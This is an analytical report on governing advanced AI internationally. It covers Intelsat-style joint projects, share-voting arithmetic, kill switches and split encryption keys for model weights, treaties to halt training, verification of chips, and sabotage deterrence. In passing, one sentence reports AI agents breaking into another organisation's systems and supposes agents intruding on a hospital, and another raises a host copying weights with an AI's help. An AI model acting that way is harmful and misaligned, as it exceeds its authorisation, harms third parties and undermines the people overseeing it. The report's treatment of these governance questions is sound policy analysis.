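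### The Intelsat precedent

Governments have shared an important commercial technology before, through Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 and built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. As William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States was far ahead of its allies and could have built the network alone. It invited them to join largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in poorer countries, but also to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served mainly rich countries.

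In August 1962 Congress passed a law creating COMSAT, a private company that would work with other countries on a satellite system. The president chose three of its fifteen directors. American negotiators avoided the United Nations because they feared the Soviet Union would delay the talks and developing countries would want one vote each. They negotiated with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia instead, and within two years reached an interim agreement to set up the system, which became Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

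A member's votes depended on its estimated use of the network. The United States started with 60.1%, and the agreement kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If a dispute over the budget, a contract or a launch lasted 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply without Europe. The Europeans could therefore only delay those decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

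In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent Intelsat agreement later. That agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped American votes at 40% and ended COMSAT's management of the system. The parties had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink by then. A lead in AI might grow instead, particularly in an intelligence explosion, and the United States would then have little reason to give up votes. The American armed forces also ran their own satellites outside Intelsat, whereas a single AI model could serve both businesses and the military.

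### Four designs

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes an AI project modeled on Intelsat. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model without the project's approval. Other governments and very large companies could buy shares. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because MacAskill hopes that China will join. A country outside the project would get some of the profits and access to the project's products if it trained no frontier models without permission and did not attack any member.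 Members would cut off AI-related trade with all other outside countries.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies develop AGI and that people and governments all over the world buy shares in one or more of them. The host government would regulate the developers and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom thinks that established property law may hold up better than an organisation invented for AGI, and that influential shareholders would defend a company against seizure. Anyone with a brokerage account can already buy shares in Google's parent company or Meta, and Anthropic's planned share sale would add another developer.

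In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and got different levels of access. The partners would begin with a pilot project. If the pilot went well, they would bring in the remaining developers by giving the project priority access to the newest chips. Belfield would exclude China because he considers the risk of theft unacceptable.

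*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international consortium that would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. It would work at one heavily guarded site, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Any state could join. Cloud companies would have to stop all outside training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 had already exceeded that limit about twentyfold. MAGIC's researchers would first try to match existing systems with safer designs, and would make those designs more capable only after proving them safe. Hausenloy and his co-authors set aside whether states would agree to this.

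| | Intelsat-style project | Open Global Investment | Allied partnership | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders, and others who buy shares | Anyone who can buy shares | The US, allied democracies and companies | All states that sign the treaty |
| Votes | By shareholding, with 52% for the US | By number and class of shares | The US decides after consulting the others | No rule proposed |
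| Profits | By shareholding, with 10% of shares for countries in good standing | By shareholding | No formula, but the US benefits most | Shared equitably, with no formula |
| Model weights | Encrypted, with parts held by each founder | With the company, perhaps in several countries | In the US, with possible copies at licensed firms | At the secure site |
| Private developers | Can work under contract, but need approval for large training runs | Stay private, though one version merges or suppresses rivals | Join the project or build smaller models | Limited to systems below the threshold |
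| China | Can join, but not as a founder | Can buy shares, perhaps up to 20% | Excluded, but might get information and inspections | Can join, and might help to lead |

### Who could outvote whom

In MacAskill's design, the eight smaller founders would have 15% of the shares between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two thirds. MacAskill's summary also requires six of the nine founders to agree to a major decision, but his draft treaty does not include this requirement.

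The next table assumes that every share carries a vote, that governments buy everything on sale, and that the eight smaller founders have equal holdings of about 1.9% each.

| Coalition | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision, by votes alone | Major decision, if six founders must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | Passes | Can only block | Can only block |
| The US and five other founders | 61.4% | Passes | Needs 5.3 more points | Needs 5.3 more points |
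| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The US and non-founders with 15% | 67% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | Fails | Can only block | Can only block |
| All non-founders | 33% | Fails | Can neither pass nor block | Can neither pass nor block |

The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone and veto any major one. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the other members could not vote to punish the United States for breaking it. Even if China bought every share on sale and won over every country that held part of the 10%, China and those countries together would fall a third of a percentage point short of a blocking vote. They could block if one of the smaller founders joined them.

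The six-founder rule would matter most if the United States found support elsewhere. Without the rule, if the Gulf states bought 15% of the shares, they and the United States could deploy a model over the objections of all the other founders. Any four founders could block the deployment under the rule, and New Zealand's objection would count as much as Japan's.

The table is also kind to the smaller members. The project would sell its shares in stages, and companies that bought some would get no votes. Before anyone had bought any of the 23%, the American share of the votes would be:

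52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) ≈ 67.5%

That is just over two thirds, so the United States could make even major decisions alone in the project's early days, when the project would probably choose its contractor and its AI's values. The treaty's drafters could prevent this by adding the six-founder rule, or by requiring two thirds of all shares, sold or unsold.

The list of major decisions also omits starting a training run, although members would need a two-thirds vote to agree on the safety policy for training. The list covers deployment, but if that means only release to customers, the United States could decide alone to use a new model inside the project to build the next one. During an intelligence explosion, that decision would matter more than whether to release the model to customers.

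### Votes and profits in Bostrom's company

Bostrom suggests separating votes from profits by issuing different classes of shares. In his illustration, a Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000, and all three earn the same profit. Class A might be open to everyone, Class B to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI, and Class C to founders and other key parties. He does not say how many shares of each class the company would issue, so the share counts below are invented.

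| Class | Shares | Total votes | Share of votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| B | 10,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 47.6% | 0.1% |

The Class C holders would have a majority of the votes if holders of half the Class B shares plus one joined them, and this alliance would own only about 0.6% of the company. Class C would also win every contested vote without allies if holders of a tenth of the other votes failed to vote, as small shareholders often do.

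Bostrom would let a foreign government buy up to perhaps 20% of the company. If China bought that stake in Class A shares, it would receive a fifth of the profits but only 9.6% of the votes. That might suit a country that wanted a share of the wealth, but a government that feared American superintelligence would probably keep trying to build its own. Bostrom expects only that a stake would make rivals somewhat less desperate to compete.

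Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude about 96% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. These figures support his argument about profits better than his argument about influence, because special shares for founders would concentrate votes far more than ordinary shareholding does.

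### Whether partners would restrain one another

A leader who wanted to use a joint project's AI against his opponents would have to deceive or persuade several other governments. Each of them would fear becoming the next target, so they would probably insist on safeguards from the start. MacAskill adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so most members of a democratic coalition would resist one who did. Belfield similarly argues that China might fear a single American leader secretly ordering a surprise attack, but that it would be much harder to get a dozen allies and companies to agree to one without anyone finding out.

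These checks depend on members being able to say no to the United States. Japan and South Korea rely on it for their defence, and the treaty would not change that. In Belfield's partnership, the allies would have no votes, only the right to complain and leave. They would have some leverage, because the United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. But MacAskill and Hadshar point out that this dependence might end once the United States had enough chips to build AGI.

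Shared control could also be slow. If automated research made AI progress ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues think possible, AI would advance about as much in the 60 days that Intelsat's members could spend on a dispute as it does now in 20 months. The harm from the delay would depend on what happened in the meantime. A long dispute would work as a safety pause if a model stayed locked until members with two thirds of the votes approved it, but could be disastrous if the project kept training until two thirds voted to stop.

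More members also mean more potential spies. In a discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one reader thought that a multilateral project could hardly keep its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it a bad idea. Hausenloy and his co-authors would let every state join MAGIC but admit only selected researchers to its most sensitive work. This would help security, but most members would have to trust a laboratory they could not look inside.

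Citizens would have less control over a joint project than over a national one. *Taking control* (2023), a companion to the MAGIC proposal, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But Dutch voters who disliked what an AI project modelled on Intelsat was doing could only elect a new government, which would control about 2% of the votes. Their parliament could at least tell the Dutch delegate how to vote. Danish ministers already need the backing of a parliamentary committee before they negotiate on important European Union laws. This would work less well for an AI project, because much of it would be secret and the delegate might not be able to tell parliament what a vote was about.

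Without a joint project, citizens of most countries may realistically have no influence over superintelligence at all. If the United States built it alone, Dutch voters, for example, would have no delegate to instruct. MacAskill admits that his list of founders is unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only version the United States would accept. That defence is fair if American consent is essential, but it is unlikely to persuade India, which would get less than 1% of the shares unless it bought more.

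The United States might not accept even these terms. MacAskill hopes that shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips would persuade it. Belfield ranks an allied project above a private one and a purely American one on legitimacy, safety and peace, but below both on feasibility. Bostrom's model needs no treaty and little public money, so companies could start on it at once.

MacAskill supports a joint project only tentatively. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, Forethought's copy of his proposal, he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that companies would make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. If both are true, there is less need for any monopoly, including the centralised national project that some Americans want.

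### If the host state seized the project

The host of a joint project has shut out its partner before. During the Second World War, Britain gave the United States much of its atomic research and sent scientists to help build the bomb. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the weapon against anyone else without the other's consent. A year later they privately agreed to keep cooperating after the war. But the plants were in the United States, and most members of Congress did not know about these agreements when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended the cooperation. Belfield notes that the United States denied both Britain and Canada access to the bomb. Britain had to build its own, which it first tested in 1952.

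MacAskill wants to make such a betrayal technically difficult. The project would encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine founders agreed. It could do this with Shamir's secret sharing, which encodes the key as a point on a curve that any six other points determine. Each founder gets one of these other points. Six founders can combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five can't, because infinitely many such curves pass through five points, just as infinitely many straight lines pass through one point.

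Six of the eight other founders could also unlock the model without the United States. American negotiators would probably demand that their part always be necessary, which would give them another veto. A more basic difficulty is that someone must decrypt the weights to run the model. While it is running, the weights are in the memory of chips in the host's building, and the host could try to copy them. Better chips could make this harder, but the other members would have to trust the chips.

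The project would also put half its computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse this. A milder alternative would let each country own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. Bostrom suggests that data centres run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres would shut down once any six countries stopped sending theirs.

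A switch is useful only if the host government cannot remove it. A host that had planned a seizure carefully might first disconnect the switches or copy the weights, perhaps with the AI's help. The switches would therefore work best as a deterrent. They would make a seizure slower, riskier and more obvious, which might give the other members time to respond.

A neutral host such as Singapore would have less power to exploit the project than the United States would. It could not use a stolen superintelligence to dominate the world as easily, and it would depend on other countries for new chips. But it would have more trouble defending the site from a great power.

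If the US government took over Bostrom's proposed company, the Fifth Amendment would entitle its foreign shareholders to just compensation, at least in peacetime. But they would lose their votes, which they would need if they feared how the government would use the AI. Bostrom therefore also suggests keeping data centres and copies of the weights abroad, much as mining companies spread their assets across countries to protect themselves from unstable governments.

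### What the US Constitution would require

A president could not take the United States into MacAskill's project or MAGIC without a vote in Congress. The Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block one. Presidents often ask both houses to pass an ordinary law instead. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, with a Senate vote of 61–38 that would have been too narrow for a treaty. The Intelsat agreement also followed a statute, the 1962 act that created COMSAT.

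Presidents can make some agreements on their own authority, as Roosevelt did at Quebec, but they cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a 52% US share of that would be $520 billion.

Even a Senate-approved treaty might not bind American companies. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that many treaty obligations have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A ban on private frontier training, with prison for offenders, would almost certainly need such a law. A treaty also cannot override the Bill of Rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Court refused to let the military try an airman's wife without a jury, despite an agreement with Britain. Developers could therefore claim just compensation if the ban amounted to a taking.

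It is less clear how much power Congress could give to an international board. The United States could constitutionally vote as a shareholder, much as it already does at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. But the board MacAskill proposes would also decide whether an American company could train a large model. The Constitution prescribes how the government appoints anyone with significant authority under American law, and foreign delegates would not be appointed that way.

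Hausenloy and his co-authors cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent for MAGIC, but in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) a federal appeals court refused to enforce limits on a pesticide that the protocol's members had agreed on. An environmental group had asked the court to enforce the limits against an American agency. The court thought that treating the members' later decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional problems, since neither Congress nor the Senate had approved them. Congress could probably avoid this problem by having an American agency issue the licences after considering the board's decision, but the agency could then ignore the board.

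An executive official would almost certainly cast the American votes, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss her for how she voted. The president would then in effect control the American 52%, which is enough to make every ordinary decision in MacAskill's project. Congress could require its own approval before the official voted on certain matters, as it has since 1945 for changes to the American contribution to the International Monetary Fund. A president might argue that such a rule interfered with diplomacy if it covered day-to-day decisions about AI.

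A president might be able to withdraw the United States from the project without Congress's approval. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, the Supreme Court declined to stop him in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). In 2023 Congress barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Congress could pass the same rule for an AI project, but no court has decided whether such a rule binds the president.

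## Agreements between rival states to limit advanced AI

Rival states unwilling to develop AI together might still agree to limit it. Each would keep its own developers but accept common restrictions and let the others check its compliance. This requires less trust than a joint project because no country would have to share its best AI. It still requires some, since a state that complies while a rival secretly cheats may lose what it was trying to protect. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with atomic weapons in 1946.

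### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect other atomic work. Robert Oppenheimer and the other experts who worked on the first version thought inspection alone would fail because making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve much of the same work. If only the authority could lawfully do that work, inspectors would only have to find anyone else doing it, without guessing its purpose.

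Baruch added a rule on punishment. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, but he insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Dean Acheson, who had overseen the first version, thought this would drive the Soviets away and add nothing, since punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and settle the controls later. The Soviets objected that Baruch's plan would open their mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. They also expected America's friends to hold a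 majority in the authority, and the veto was their only protection against it. The Americans replied that a ban without inspection would rely on each state's word.

The UN's atomic commission approved the plan in late December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council and it was never adopted. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so perhaps no terms would have stopped him.

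A freeze on AI would raise the same question of who gives up what first. China could complain much as Gromyko did, because American companies could keep the stronger models they had already trained and most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres. Americans could complain that they had given up a lead.

### An inspection agency and a chip treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield, who also proposed the allied AI partnership, suggests a similar bargain for AI. An International AI Agency would check that each country regulated its largest training runs. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

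He thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each type of equipment on the main nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. His modest first steps would be joint testing of models and a registry that gave every advanced chip its own number. He expects the whole system to take years or decades to build.

Access to chips is a weaker incentive for a country that makes its own. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was building its own supply and ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind.

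### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Belfield's system would let frontier training continue under supervision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, wants to stop it, perhaps for decades, because its researchers think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Its draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets limits on the number of calculations used to train a model:

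| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Companies could keep running their existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ calculations. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. States would also ban research that made general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, with exceptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

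An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new decision. A technical body would propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its head could change them at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

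China would have an equal vote, so this design avoids the Soviet fear of a hostile majority. It also avoids the dispute over punishment in Baruch's plan, because a country could respond to a violation without the council's permission. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with one state disabling another's data centres.

Scher and colleagues admit that the main political obstacle is that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade leaders, and that one country would gain little by stopping alone. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

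### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, doubt that states would keep a promise to observe a moratorium on advanced AI. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would ban, and that a treaty nobody can verify is "toothless".

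*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will restrain one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to build superintelligence and dominate the rest, its rivals would have reason to stop it whether that state kept control of the AI or lost it. They could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power plants, and finally fire missiles at them. The paper argues that no state would try, because each would expect this response. It also claims that the great powers are already roughly in this situation, and that the arrangement needs no long negotiation.

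"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that rival states would have to cooperate to keep deterrence through threats of sabotage stable. States should tell one another which acts would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They should also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only running a chatbot. Because these measures require agreement between rivals, Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to the treaty's supporters than their remark about toothless treaties suggests.

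According to the 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence by threat of sabotage requires that the forbidden activity be clear and visible to outsiders, and that the state making the threat have both the means and the will to carry it out. It is uncertain whether sabotage would work repeatedly, or whether governments would develop the methods in time.

Visibility seems the hardest condition to meet. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could only guess how much of the company's faster progress was due to AI. A foreign spy would usually know less, and might miss an intelligence explosion in ordinary data centres or report one that was not happening. A false report might lead the spy's government to attack for no reason. Deterrence by sabotage requires a state to act on its estimate of what a rival's research will lead to, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation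 for an attack that everyone can see.

### Checking chips, data centres and researchers

Both the treaty and the deterrence proposal depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and the first step is to find their chips. Scher and colleagues measure computing power against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. Intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and one with fewer than 100 may be very difficult to find.

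Under the draft treaty, states would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared data centre, where its owner could still use it remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would notice the rule. Each of these chips can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second. If a cluster of 16 ran at half its maximum speed, it would reach the point at which a training run needs approval in:

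10²² ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 625,000 seconds

That is about a week. Reaching the banned level would take a hundred times as long, or about two years.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. This is feasible for now because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and only two or three companies make most of the special memory these processors need.

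Next, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. With current methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could hinder training by requiring slow cables between chips. They could also install cameras, measure the power supply and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. Chips that reported on their own use would be less intrusive, but secure versions might take two to five years to develop.

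Checking compliance with the ban on research would mean watching the people with the skills to advance frontier AI, who perhaps number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. American and Chinese officials would interview some of them, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside the riskiest organisations.

There are precedents for intrusive monitoring. American and Russian inspectors carried out hundreds of visits under the START I treaty on nuclear weapons, and the IAEA runs more than 1,400 cameras around the world. But missiles and enriched uranium are easier to recognise than a forbidden computation.

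A determined state could cheat in several ways. It could buy smuggled chips, which leave few records, or hide chips in military data centres. The draft treaty would let sensitive sites limit foreign inspectors' physical access, since no army would accept it otherwise. A state could also divide one training run among many small clusters. With no loss of efficiency, 100 clusters of 16 chips would reach the banned level in about a week, using roughly $50 million of hardware. In practice they would lose some efficiency. The treaty would forbid linking the clusters, but each would look legal on its own.

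A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, an idea the draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Executive Council would have to approve it. If the council's unanimity rule applied, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

### Barnett's closing window

All this checking depends on conditions that may not last. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, argues this in detail in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), where he asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI in a few years would still be able to.

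The first problem is that although most AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres, the number of chips elsewhere is growing fast. A secret project would need enough untracked chips, but these could be a small share of the world's total.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they let people do more with the chips that inspectors miss. Estimates of how fast they reduce the computation needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a model takes two years to train on the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored. At the slow rate, training an equally capable model would take nine days after four years of progress:

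730 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 9

At the fast rate, it would take 12 days after only one year. Governments could lower the limit, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips.

The third problem is that nobody can prove that a model no longer exists. Developers copy the weights many times during training, and those of the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch what people did with small computers, and if its weights had leaked, limiting its use might be impossible.

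Barnett thinks better algorithms and leaked models are almost impossible to reverse, and that the spread of hardware is difficult to reverse. Political obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspections, can change with a new government. Nobody knows where the point of no return is for any of these, so he wants governments to act early with measures that would not stop AI development now. They would track chips, build location reporting into new ones, keep the supply chain narrow and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it.

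His case for acting early is strong if restraint might one day be necessary, since the early steps require much less sacrifice than a halt. But he sets a low threshold for danger, which includes any AI that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one. By autumn 2026, AI was doing much of the work at the companies that develop it, yet he still treats existing models as safe to run. METR found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, which gives his view some support. But that view is less secure than it was in 2025, when the draft treaty relied on the same assumption.

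There is also a case for letting the technology spread, because no single ruler can monopolise strong AI if many countries and companies have it. Keeping chips in a few large data centres would make AI easier to restrain, but also easier for one government to seize.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, have agreed to far less than any of these designs would require. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They held no further official AI talks for two years. In May 2026, President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual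 Distrust*).

The United States and China formally established an AI dialogue when Xi visited Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which both governments announced, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

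*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The published terms don't settle whether Washington would have to warn Beijing, or how soon. An early warning could stop China from mistaking an accident for an attack, so the channel is useful even with vague terms. But officials who have no duty to report an embarrassing failure may keep quiet about it.

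Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version covers only the start of a large operation, whereas the first covers every decision, including which target a drone attacks.

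No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted aim is broader than Bessent's and doesn't mention military operations. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a commitment by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

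Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they have not yet decided what counts as a major action or how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. An officer who had ten seconds to approve a machine's plan would arguably satisfy either version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice unless someone defined which decisions humans must make.

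After the Shenzhen summit, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He did not say what these measures would be. At the summit, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are compatible if he meant that each country would make similar rules of its own, but an inspection agency would be hard to reconcile with them.

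The rivalry continued. In September, Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous warfare. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The September and November terms do not limit model training or let inspectors into data centres. They could still be a first step, since the draft treaty also envisages starting with transparency. Much depends on whether officials can work out the details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, the leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process". CAISI, the main American testing body, has a small budget for that work.

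### Whether a treaty would restrain rulers at home

A treaty with foreign inspections would stop a president from building superintelligence in secret, or at least make it much riskier. Inspectors from a rival state such as China would have a strong reason to look, and the president could not dismiss them as if they were inspectors general. Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, and that a halt would give countries time to prepare their institutions. Their argument is a good reply to people who oppose a treaty only because it would increase state power, since superintelligence could increase that power far more.

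But the government would need new powers to carry out the treaty. It would keep a register of large computer clusters, know what they were running and be able to shut them down. It would also track where AI researchers worked and punish them for forbidden research, which under the draft includes teaching and publishing. In the United States, this would raise the question of whether the First Amendment allows such restrictions, which the courts never settled for nuclear secrets. If a company had criticised a president, he could accuse it of an illegal training run and use the same powers against it. In China, which already restricts its leading AI researchers' travel, the treaty would mainly give existing controls a new justification.

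The checks might also be weakest at the sites where abuse would do the most harm. Military and intelligence sites could limit foreign inspectors' access, while private data centres would face full inspection. Existing models would also stay in use during a halt, and a minister could still use them against his opponents.

The two governments on the Executive Council would restrain each other only as long as they wanted to. The draft lets the technical body permit larger training runs for activities it considers safe, unless a council member objects. If an American president and a Chinese leader each wanted a more powerful model for domestic surveillance, neither would have to object to the other's training run. Their citizens would have no vote on the council and might never learn of the exemption.

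Better design could reduce these dangers. Belfield describes auditors sending randomly chosen chips a mathematical challenge that a chip busy with an undeclared training run could not answer in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a data centre and report only whether it complied. Congress could also require a judge's approval for searches. Its 1998 law carrying out the treaty banning chemical weapons required the government to get a warrant if a company refused an inspection.

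Deterrence by sabotage would need less surveillance at home but would give Congress even less control. A treaty on this scale would need the Senate's consent or an ordinary law. But a president can order covert sabotage abroad on his own authority, and in exceptional cases has to tell only eight members of Congress. The target might respond by attacking American data centres or power plants, and the public would then be in a conflict that almost none of its elected representatives had known about.
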